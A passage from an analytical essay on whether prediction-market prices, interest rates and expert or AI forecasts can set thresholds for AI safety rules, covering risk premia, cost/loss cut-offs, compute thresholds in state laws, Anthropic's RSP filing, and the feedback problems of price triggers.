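| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd attributes some of these errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Another mistake was to treat benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps. On the logarithmic scale Todd uses, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

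Forecasters did better in a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large miss among the benchmarks was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This miss is concerning because cyberattacks are one of the dangers a safety rule might address.

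These are surveys, not market prices, and the questions aren't independent, because one surprisingly good model raises many scores at once. Still, the errors mostly point in the same direction, so averaging more opinions would not have removed them. If there had been a 5-cent contract in 2025 on FrontierMath passing 90% by the end of 2026, the usual correction for favourite-longshot bias would have lowered the estimated chance, even though the Yes side would have paid out.

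Forecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores, but their forecasts of AI's effects on society did not show the same bias. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. Someone who raises every AI probability to correct for the benchmark forecasts could therefore overestimate the chance of disruption.

A market on the leading model may also miss the most impressive capabilities. In September 2026 an OpenAI system seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. On 13 October, according to another 商傳媒 report, Polymarket's contract on the best model of the month gave Google a 70% chance and OpenAI less than 1%. Traders may still have been right, because such markets have usually settled on a public leaderboard, which leaves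 out unreleased models.

### A contract that nobody could collect on

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2030. As with any event contract, the price depends on the event's probability weighted by what a dollar is worth if the event happens. A dollar is worth nothing to a dead trader, so the price is zero whether the probability is 1% or 90%. Even someone who thinks extinction is likely gains nothing by buying Yes and has reason to buy No, which pays in every outcome where anyone can spend the money. A reader commenting on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* described a bettor's reasoning as "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

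In practice the Yes price might stay above zero, because traders who bet against an event must lock up capital, which can keep the price of even an impossible event at several cents. A price of 5 cents on extinction might therefore reflect only the return that traders can get elsewhere.

The reader's comment also objects to contracts on large but survivable disasters, such as a fall of 10% in the world's population, because their prices leave out the worst cases. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that people survive, in which a dollar is worth three times as much as usual. A contract that covers both this disaster and extinction would have these prices:

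| Chance of survivable disaster | Chance of extinction | Total chance | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 2.9 cents |
| 1% | 5% | 6% | 3.1 cents |
| 1% | 20% | 21% | 3.7 cents |

The total probability rises 21-fold from the top row of the table to the bottom, while the price rises by about a quarter. The price is almost three times the probability in the top row, because survivors need money badly, but less than a fifth of it in the bottom row.

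*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* raises the same doubt about outcomes less extreme than extinction, in which traders expect someone to seize their property. Great abundance also lowers a contract's price. If AI has a 20% chance of making everyone ten times richer, and the value of a dollar would fall in proportion, a contract on that outcome costs 2.4 cents. The prices above 60 cents for an AGI announcement suggest that traders expect to have a use for money afterwards, perhaps because they expect the announcement long before any transformation of the economy.

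### Reading AI expectations from interest rates

Bonds avoid part of this problem. An event contract divides one future dollar between Yes and No, so the outcomes in which nobody can use the dollar drop out of the price. A bond exchanges money now for money later, and the chance of extinction is a reason to prefer money now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this to ask whether investors expected transformative AI. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect the available information.)

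People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to die. Lenders then need a higher return. In the standard model, the yearly real interest rate, which excludes inflation, is approximately

r = ρ + x + γg,

where ρ measures impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ is aversion to risk. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 20% raises it to 21%, and a 10% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 13%.

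Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, makes the same case with standard asset-pricing theory. The argument holds only if investors have thought about AI, act on their beliefs when they save and borrow, and value an extra dollar less once they are rich.

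Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the last of these premises, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made today's goods cheaper, an extra dollar would matter less to people who already had plenty of those goods. But if AI led to a cure for ageing, people might save as much as they could to afford the cure, and interest rates could fall.

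In the model in Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, interest rates are high even before a breakthrough because households compete for the wealth that will determine how much they gain from AI. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, while households accept lower returns on productive capital. The result supports using interest rates as a signal, but it also means the return on capital could be misleading.

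Another objection is that people who fear extinction don't go on spending sprees, because they would be ruined if they survived. But the theory requires only that many people save a little less. The large holders of long-term bonds might not do so. A pension fund, for example, has to provide for its members' retirement whatever its managers think about AI. Investors who disagree with the market can bet on higher rates, but they profit in time to enjoy the money only if other investors change their minds before the disaster.

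Even if all the premises hold, interest rates are a weak signal of moderate probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that extinction will make a 30-year bond worthless. That lowers the bond's price by 20% and raises its yearly return by −ln(0.8)/30, or about 0.74 percentage points. A 5% chance adds only 0.17 points. Government borrowing, an ageing population or a change in inflation risk could easily produce or hide changes of that size. Low rates are therefore better evidence against near-certain transformation than against a 5% chance of catastrophe. High rates would be ambiguous, because expectations of rapid growth and of extinction would both raise them.

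Share prices can suggest the opposite. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that if investors expected such AI, interest rates would be high, as would the share prices of companies that stood to benefit. Polymarket's valuation contracts fit the second prediction, since they imply that Anthropic is probably worth more than $1.5 trillion. But an AI company could also be worth that much if it were very profitable in an otherwise ordinary economy.

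### Loans and smaller events

A bet on catastrophe can be structured as a loan, so that whoever wins is paid while still alive. The person who expects the disaster gets money now and repays more if it doesn't happen. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 on these terms. Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

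If the lender could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, $100 would have grown to about $129 in 13 years. The loan breaks even when the chance of survival times $200 equals $129, which means a 35% chance of the world ending. If the lender also sees a 10% chance that the borrower won't repay, the break-even chance of the world ending falls to 28%. In a market for such loans, lenders wouldn't know the borrowers personally. Collateral would protect the lenders, but a borrower who has to lock up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the disaster.

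Another approach is a chain of short contracts, each of which settles on the price of the next. Traders would get their money within a year instead of waiting decades. But if the last contract is on extinction, its price should be near zero, so the one before it should also be near zero, and so on back to the first.

Contracts on smaller precursor events avoid this problem. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* gives the example of an AI-enabled cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Banks and exchanges would probably survive it, and most traders' wealth would hardly change, so the price should contain only a small risk premium. Such attacks might also happen often enough to provide a record to check the prices against.

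Forecasters still have to convert the price into a chance of catastrophe. Suppose the precursor contract costs 10 cents and is correctly priced, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% after a precursor attack and 0.5% without one. The total is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 1%. If the contract's price doubles, the total rises to 1.4%. But if the chance of catastrophe without a precursor attack is 3%, the same doubling raises the total only from 3.2% to 3.4%. The contract provides none of these conditional probabilities, and they may change after an attack if governments take new precautions.

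A list of precursors can also omit the danger that matters. The Sentinel author points out that defences against one threat may lead an attacker to choose another. If governments and companies prepare mainly for biological weapons, for instance, the price of a contract on a biological attack could fall while the overall danger stayed the same.

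## Choosing a threshold from a price

Before a probability can set off a safety rule, someone has to decide how high it must be for a precaution to be worth its cost. A precaution that would prevent a disaster completely pays for itself on average if

probability of the disaster × loss avoided > cost of the precaution.

The cut-off probability is therefore the cost of the precaution divided by the loss from the disaster. Suppose a year of the precaution costs $10 billion, the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and an event contract on a disaster within the year trades at 3 cents. The cut-off is 1%. A 3% chance would be well above it, and the precaution would prevent $30 billion in losses on average.

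But if a dollar is worth three times as much in the disaster as it is otherwise, the real-world odds are a third of the 3 to 97 that the price implies. The probability is then 1.02% and the average saving is $10.2 billion, so the precaution barely pays for itself. The table shows how the answer changes with the value of a dollar in the disaster.

| Value of a dollar in the disaster, relative to normal times | Real-world chance at a price of 3 cents | Price at which the chance reaches 1% |
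|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.0 cents |
| 1.1 | 2.7% | 1.1 cents |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.0 cents |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.9 cents |
| 5 | 0.6% | 4.8 cents |

Nobody observes this ratio directly, and it can change quickly. In the credit-swap data of Berndt and colleagues, the cost of protection rose from 1.75 times the expected loss in 2005 to 10.7 times in 2009. If the ratio for an event contract rose in the same way, a price of 3 cents would mean a chance of about 1.7% in the calm year and 0.3% in the crisis, which are on opposite sides of the cut-off.

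The loss avoided also depends on how well the precaution works. If it removes only a fifth of the risk, the $10 billion cost has to be compared with an avoided loss of $200 billion, and the cut-off rises to 5%.

### The case for using the price unadjusted

Kocherlakota (2013), in *Optimal Outlooks*, and Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015), in *Market-Based Probabilities*, argued that policymakers should not remove the risk premium, because policymakers act on behalf of households. A household may pay a lot for flood insurance even if it thinks a flood is very unlikely, because it would badly need the money after one. A regulator who values a dollar saved in a flood the same as any other dollar ignores that need.

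In the earlier notation, p is the real-world probability, and an extra dollar is worth m1 in the disaster and m0 otherwise. Preventing a loss of L is worth p × m1 × L to the household. The cost C, which it pays whether or not the disaster would have happened, is worth C × (p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0). The benefit is larger when

q × L > C,

where q is the risk-neutral probability, or roughly the price. On this view the relevant figure is 3%, and the precaution is worth three times its cost.

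The general proof works the same way. Suppose a regulator can choose any amount of a precaution, and bₙ is the net benefit, in dollars, of a little more of it in state n. At the best amount for households, Σ pₙmₙbₙ = 0, because otherwise they would gain from a little more or a little less. State prices are proportional to pₙmₙ, so this is equivalent to Σ qₙbₙ = 0. The regulator can therefore find the best amount from prices and the precaution's benefits, without knowing what households believe or how much they dislike risk.

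This argument also answers the complaint that market prices forecast badly. The usual measures of forecast accuracy give errors the same weight in a disaster as in an ordinary year, although households care more about the errors in a disaster. Feldman and colleagues add that a price may rise because the event has become more likely or because it would do more harm, and both are reasons to do more about it.

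A regulator should apply the weight only once. If officials have already raised the $1 trillion loss to $3 trillion because victims would be desperate for money, multiplying the higher figure by 3% would give $90 billion, three times the correct $30 billion.

Feldman and colleagues also want policymakers to follow households' beliefs where these differ from a statistical model, because nobody can say whose probabilities are correct. This is harder to accept for a safety rule. If contracts priced at 3 cents pay out only 1% of the time because traders overrate long shots, a regulator who prepares for a 3% risk spends public money based on a known error.

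### Whose losses the price reflects

The equivalence holds for the people who trade. Feldman and colleagues concede that few households trade options, but they take some comfort that households could. Those who stay out presumably see little to gain, which suggests that they value money in each state much as traders do. In *Optimal Policy and Market-Based Expectations*, Bauer and Rudebusch (2015) replied that many households are effectively shut out, and that foreign investors, whose welfare isn't a US policymaker's responsibility, often move US prices.

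The objection seems stronger for prediction markets, where a small share of accounts does most of the trading. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would make a dollar worth five times as much to the people it hits, but only 1.1 times as much to traders who live elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens would be worth 4.8 cents to the people at risk, but if they have no savings to buy it with, it will trade near 1.1 cents. In Feldman and colleagues' model, too, a policymaker who follows prices does too little about outcomes in which people want more money but can't arrange to have it.

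### Losses too large to price

A price measures the value of one more dollar, but a precaution against a disaster may change people's wealth a great deal. Suppose the disaster would cut the victims' consumption by two thirds, and the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to consumption. The first dollar of loss avoided is worth three times as much as a dollar in normal times, but the last is worth only about the same as a normal dollar. The average over the whole loss is about 1.65 times the normal value, so the benefit in the example is about $17 billion, not the $30 billion that the 3-cent price implies.

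A loss of $1 trillion is about 3% of a year's US output. If the whole country shared it, a dollar might be worth 1.1 times as much, and the two readings would be 2.7% and 3.0%, so the choice between them would hardly matter. The choice matters when a disaster ruins the people it hits, but then the value of a single dollar is a poor guide to the value of the precaution. For human extinction, the price would be zero, so the rule would never require anything.

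*On the Use of Market-Based Probabilities for Policy Decisions* (Armenter, 2015) shows that the error can reverse a yes-or-no decision. In one example, the chance of heavy rain is 5%. Without a dam, households consume 1 unit if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. A dam prevents the flood and irrigates valuable crops, which raises consumption by 9.5 units if it rains, but it lowers consumption by half a unit if it doesn't. With logarithmic utility, households are better off with the dam.

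A regulator who relies on prices would build the dam only if the risk-neutral probability of rain, q, were above 5%, the point at which 9.5q equals 0.5(1 − q). If traders expect the dam, they expect everyone to be rich if it rains, so a contract on rain costs only 2.2 cents and the regulator doesn't build. If they expect no dam, the contract costs 20.8 cents and the regulator builds. Feldman and colleagues avoid this contradiction because their policymaker can adjust the policy by small amounts. Many safety rules are more like the decision to build the dam, since a developer either pauses a training run or doesn't.

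### Lives and missing markets

Armenter's other main objection concerns benefits that aren't money. If a policy saves lives, and people value that separately from how much they can buy, the best policy depends on real-world probabilities and not on the value of a dollar. Suppose the $1 trillion in the example is the value of lives, at the rate people would pay for safety in normal times. After the disaster a dollar is worth three times as much, so people would give up only a third as many dollars, or $333 billion, for the same safety. Multiplying that by 3% gives $10 billion, so the precaution exactly breaks even.

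A regulator therefore needs to know what would be lost before choosing between the 1% and the 3%. There is a good case for using the 3% for destroyed property, subject to the problem of large losses. But if the regulator uses it for deaths valued at normal rates, the calculation includes an adjustment for the victims' need for money, even though they lose their lives rather than money.

The argument also requires a price for every outcome that affects the decision. In a later version of the paper, Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues state the result for complete markets, where people can trade a claim on each possible state. Markets in AI contracts are far from complete. Suppose a contract on an AI-enabled cyberattack that causes at least $1 billion in damage costs 10 cents. If every such attack would cause $1 billion in damage, the weighted loss is $100 million. If every one would cause $1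 trillion, it is $100 billion. A $10 billion precaution would be far too expensive in the first case, at 100 times the weighted loss, but worthwhile in the second, at a tenth of it.

Contracts with higher damage thresholds would narrow the range, but the most extreme contracts usually trade least. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities*, the bank uses dealers' quotes where there is little or no trading. Feldman and colleagues extrapolate to estimate the extreme outcomes, which they note are usually the ones policymakers care about most. For assets with a wide bid-ask spread, they suggest calculating an upper and a lower bound. With a bid of 0.8 cents and an ask of 5.2, for example, the midpoint is 3 cents, but the bounds fall on either side of the 1% cut-off even before any adjustment for risk.

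Bauer and Rudebusch describe a case in which a price trigger would probably have misfired. Inflation expectations for five to ten years ahead, calculated from US bond prices, fell from 2.5% to 1.8% after mid-2014. Taken literally, the fall was a reason for the Federal Reserve to loosen policy. But in 2011 the same measure had dropped by more than a percentage point while inflation was rising and long-run survey expectations were steady. Investors frightened by Europe's debt crisis had rushed into ordinary Treasury bonds rather than the less liquid inflation-protected ones. Bauer and Rudebusch thought money flowing out of Europe was probably an important cause of the later fall too.

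### How AI rules set their thresholds now

AI safety rules mostly rely on tests of what a model can do, or on the computing power used to train it. In September 2023, Anthropic based its first Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated capability. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to strengthen its protections against misuse and theft of the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

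These thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A laboratory trial gave an ambiguous result, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic wrote the same month, in a note on its threshold for automated AI research, that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold now required more subjective judgement than the company liked.

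The cost/loss rule helps with this problem because it doesn't require certainty that a model has crossed the safety threshold. If a safeguard costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, a 1% chance of that loss is enough to justify it. Anthropic took a similar approach when it activated its stricter safeguards in cases of doubt. But it found that its uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

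US state laws use numbers that are easier to check. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that operations used in later modifications count towards the total. Both laws also define a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

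Earlier versions of these rules used the price of computing power. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The thresholds for a modified version of such a model were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

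The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also combined 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. JD Supra describes a lower threshold of $5 million for distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. A developer counted as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

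None of the dollar limits on computing costs remain. An amendment replaced the spending test for developers with the $500 million revenue test (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

### What 10^26 operations cost

Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Developers typically get well under half of that in practice. At 40%, the number of GPU-hours needed is

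10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million,

or about four weeks on 100,000 chips. The Polymarket prices from early December 2026 pointed to an average H200 rent of around $6 an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations cost about $417 million.

The estimate is rough, ranging from $333 million at 50% chip utilization to $556 million at 30%. Either training at 8-bit precision or leasing chips long-term at $3 an hour could halve it. It covers only the training run that counts towards the limit, not failed experiments or salaries.

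At a rent of $6 an hour, the $100 million limit in SB 1047 would have made no difference to models above 10^26 operations, because they would all cost far more than that to train. At $1.44 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost exactly $100 million. If the rent fell to $1, they would cost $69 million, and the law would cover only models above 1.44 × 10^26 operations. Falling rents would therefore remove some models from the law's coverage as more developers became able to afford them.

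Under New York's original $5 million limit, the rental price of computing power alone could have determined whether the law covered a distilled model. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^24 operations costs $2.8 million to train at $2 an hour and $8.3 million at $6. The law would therefore have covered the model only when rental prices were high, even though its capabilities were the same.

A dollar limit also requires a choice of which rental price to use. The on-demand price may be twice what a developer pays on a long lease, and the CFTC has asked whether anyone can verify the private prices behind indexes for GPU futures. The revenue test avoids that problem, but under either law a start-up that trains a very capable model before selling anything is not a large developer, however much it has spent.

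### Rules that a forecast can trigger

Tests and spending limits apply to models that already exist or are in training. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposed a rule that would take effect earlier. A government agency or independent body would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if a developer's current plans went ahead.

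If a probability passed a set level, the developer would have to pause frontier development while people carried out an audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. Abaluck wants every question to be as precise as an event contract. One example is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by 1 June 2029, given that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 by a certain date without extra biological safeguards. The incident would count only if the model were a substantial cause of the deaths.

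These forecasts would contain no risk premium and tie up nobody's money, and the forecasters would see evidence that outside traders can't. They would use market prices as one input. Abaluck also suggests internal markets in which a developer gives employees money that they have to use for trading.

The forecasters may not be accurate enough. In Abaluck's analysis of ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, the best language models had improved since 2024 and were about as accurate as the median member of the public, but still less accurate than superforecasters. The proposal therefore uses superforecasters as a check and tests the models on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark scores. Success on those would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the models can distinguish a 0.1% risk of a disaster from a 1% risk.

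Abaluck leaves the trigger level for separate analysis, saying only that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action. The cost/loss rule gives a far lower figure. Even at $1 million per life, eight billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion, so a pause that cost $1 trillion and removed the risk completely would have a cut-off of 0.0125%. If the pause removed only a tenth of the risk and postponed the rest, the cut-off would be 0.125%. No forecaster has a record that could justify relying on distinctions this fine between probabilities, and a rule with such a low cut-off might never allow development to resume.

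The calculation also requires an estimate of how much a pause would reduce the risk, which the forecasts don't provide. Abaluck acknowledges this, saying the forecasts can indicate that some action is needed, but not which action. Combining several risks is also difficult. Abaluck mentions using the highest probability as a possible headline figure. Five independent risks of 2% each would then appear as 2%, although the chance that at least one happens is 9.6%.

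A forecast has already helped trigger one company's safety rule. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

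The policy's test is whether Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the earlier rate. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to speed up further if the trend continued. Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores reflect past research. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

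Observed data hadn't settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the company's internal figures, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't yet crossed the threshold.

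*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October METR's estimate was about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That makes it roughly as likely as not that the pace had doubled. Whether even odds are enough depends on what the threshold requires. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. These include keeping central records of critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats. The burden of these measures is small compared with the losses they might prevent, so even odds should be more than enough to justify them. Even odds might not justify a long pause, but the policy doesn't require one.

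Outsiders can't check the forecast itself. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also has to carry out whatever requirements its own forecast triggers, so if they ever become burdensome, it has a reason to avoid forecasts that trigger them.

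### Prices, panels and tests as inputs

One advantage of using a price is that neither the developer nor the regulator chooses it. It can also change within minutes of public news. But traders can't respond to evidence they haven't seen. If the best evidence about AI progress is in Anthropic's redacted figures, the price of a public contract on that progress won't reflect it unless insiders trade, which they may not be allowed to do.

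An expert panel can see confidential evidence under an agreement, and can give a probability for extinction, which a market contract can't. A regulator can also ask a panel for the chance of a disaster with and without the precaution, and use the difference in the cost/loss rule. But panels can also be wrong. In Todd's comparison of AI forecasts, superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress, so a regulator who relied on their agreement would have been misled.

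Of the three, only tests examine the model itself. If a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, that is good evidence that it lacked the skill when tested, provided the testers tried hard enough to bring it out. The result is weaker evidence about the next model, and Anthropic's biology tests became inconclusive just as the models approached the threshold.

Armenter suggests that a policymaker should start from an existing estimate and revise it in light of prices, instead of relying on prices alone. One practical way to do this is to set a price that triggers only a review. Suppose the contract in the first example reaches 3 cents, and the regulator thinks the real-world chance is equally likely to be 3% or 0.3%. The average is 1.65%, so taking the precaution immediately would bring an average net gain of $6.5 billion. If a review could establish which chance is right, the regulator would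 act only in the 3% case, for a net gain of $20 billion half the time, or $10 billion on average.

The review is therefore worth $3.5 billion, and a month's delay would cost only about $0.8 billion of that. If the review reached the wrong answer a fifth of the time, it would be worth only $0.8 billion, and the delay would cost most of that. A price trigger for a review makes sense when people with access to better evidence can finish the work quickly.

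The trigger for a review can also be much more sensitive than the trigger for the precaution itself. If each review costs $20 million and only one in a hundred uncovers a 3% risk, the average return is still $200 million per review. The price can be a useful trigger for reviews without equaling the probability, as long as it tends to rise when the danger does. Because betting against an event ties up capital, even an impossible event can trade at several cents for years, so a jump from 3 to 6 cents within a week is a better reason for a review than a price that has always been 6.

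A low price is no reason to cancel a review that a worrying test result has prompted. A contract can stay at 1 cent because nobody has traded it since the test, or because the people who would most need the payout can't afford to buy the contract.

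## What happens to a price once a rule depends on it

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a disaster happens within a year, and a regulator takes a precaution whenever the contract's price reaches 10 cents. The precaution cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. If the price is 10 cents or more, the regulator acts and the contract is worth 2 cents. If the price is lower, the regulator does nothing and the contract is worth 20 cents. So no price matches what the contract is worth, even if every trader knows both risks exactly and can trade for free. A price trigger violates premise 5 by design, because that premise was that nobody changes the event in response to the price.

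People could still trade the contract. Someone who buys at 9 cents gains 11 cents on average if the price stays below 10 cents. But if the purchase pushes the price to 10 cents, the buyer has paid 9 cents for something worth 2. The price might therefore stay just below 10 cents because nobody is willing to make the purchase that would trigger the rule.

Other triggers allow more than one accurate price. Suppose a regulator restricts a bank when a contract on its failure reaches 30 cents, and the restrictions frighten depositors, raising the chance of failure from 15% to 40%. Prices of 15 and 40 cents would then both be accurate, and the bank's chance of failure would depend on which price traders expect.

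A price can affect the event it forecasts even when no formal rule depends on it. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes how Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would leave the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19% before the June debate to about 50% the next day. Donors and party officials could then react to those odds as well as to the debate. The paper doesn't show that the odds changed anyone's decision, and most of its argument is conceptual.

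### Reading a price that anticipates the response

A regulator who uses judgement instead of a fixed trigger faces a similar problem. Suppose the regulator wants to act when the underlying risk, meaning the risk if nobody acts, is 10% or more, and that acting removes nine tenths of it. If traders expect the regulator to get this right, the contract trades at 2 cents when the underlying risk is 2%, and also when it is 20%, because acting would cut the risk to 2%. The price reaches 10 cents only if disaster is certain without action, so a regulator who waits for that price will almost never act.

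Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) analysed the general case in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*. In their model, traders know the state of a firm exactly, while an official sees only its share price and a rough estimate of its state. If the official's action would lower the share price, a worse state always means a lower price, so the official can work out the state from the price alone. If the action would raise the share price, two different states can produce the same price. The official can then always make the right decision only if the largest possible error in the estimate is less than half the distance between those two states.

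In the disaster example, a fairly crude estimate is enough. Suppose the regulator's estimate can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the underlying risk is 2%, the estimate will be at most 6%, and if it is 20%, the estimate will be at least 6.7%. The regulator can therefore tell which of the two risks produced a 2-cent price, but it needs both the price and the estimate to do so.

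If the estimate is somewhat less precise, the official may still make the right decision, but may also act too often or too rarely. If it is very imprecise, no price is consistent, which Bond and colleagues interpret to mean that dealers stop trading.

They also examined four other ways to make the price informative:

- Watching both the firm's shares and its debt rules out the mistaken outcomes when the official's estimate is moderately precise, but doesn't help when it is poor.
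- Publishing the official's estimate has the same effect, though a bank may give supervisors less access if it knows they will publish what they find.
- A second contract that pays $1 if the official acts solves the problem in the model however poor the estimate is. It requires an action that everyone can observe and verify.
- Committing in advance to a rule based on the price ensures that a consistent price exists, but the official then has to act wrongly in some states.

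In the disaster example, the regulator can use the second contract to calculate the underlying risk as the disaster price divided by (1 − 0.9 × the action price). If the disaster contract costs 2 cents and the action contract costs $1, the underlying risk is 20%. If the action contract costs 90 cents, the risk is 10.5%. A 10-cent error in the action contract's price can cut the estimate almost in half.

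A regulator could commit to a rule that increases the precaution gradually, from nothing at a price of 5 cents to full strength at 15. An underlying risk of 20% then gives a price of 10.4 cents and a precaution at 54% of full strength, while a risk of 40% gives 12.6 cents and 76%. The regulator can now infer the underlying risk from the price. But the remaining risk in the first case is 10.4%, five times what the full precaution would leave. Once it has done so, the regulator will want to go further than the rule allows, and if traders expect that, the original problem returns.

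All these solutions assume that traders already know the risk. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) points out that a government that learns from prices can weaken the incentive to trade on information. Traders then earn less from a discovery the more useful it is to the public. For example, someone who discovers that the underlying risk is 20% and buys at 5 cents loses 3 cents per contract if the purchase alerts the regulator.

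### Bank debt that converts at a market price

The closest real design is the contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, which is bank debt that turns into shares when the bank gets into trouble. The bank then owes less just when it would struggle to raise money. Early proposals used a fall in the bank's share price as the trigger. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2015), in *A Reexamination of Contingent Convertibles with Stock Price Triggers*, counted more than 300 issues, worth over $360 billion, all of which used capital ratios from the bank's accounts instead.

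Those ratios give little warning. Shortly before Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the average ratio of the large banks that would soon fail or need public help rose above the average for other large banks. The market values of these troubled banks had fallen well before then.

*On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) argues that a share-price trigger generally leaves a bank with either several share prices consistent with the rule or none. *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information* (Berg and Schliephake, 2024) gives an example of a bank with assets of $99, ordinary debt of $80, a contingent convertible bond (CoCo) worth $10 and a single share. The CoCo converts into three new shares if the share price is $5 or less. Without conversion, the share is worth 99 − 80 − 10 = $9, which is above the trigger. With conversion, four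 shares divide $19 and are worth $4.75 each, which is below it. Both prices are therefore consistent with the rule, though this depends on the number of new shares.

| New shares on conversion | Asset values that cause a problem | Consistent share prices there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above $90, up to $95 | None |
| 2 | None | – |
| 3 | Above $95, up to $100 | Two |

With two new shares, the CoCo's owners exchange a $10 claim for two $5 shares at the trigger, so conversion transfers no value. Sundaresan and Wang concluded that a unique price requires this condition. But conversion then doesn't punish shareholders, and many supporters of CoCos wanted that punishment to discourage banks from taking excessive risks. Sundaresan and Wang add that if there are two possible prices, the CoCo's owners benefit from early conversion and shareholders from late conversion or none, so both may try to manipulate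 the share price.

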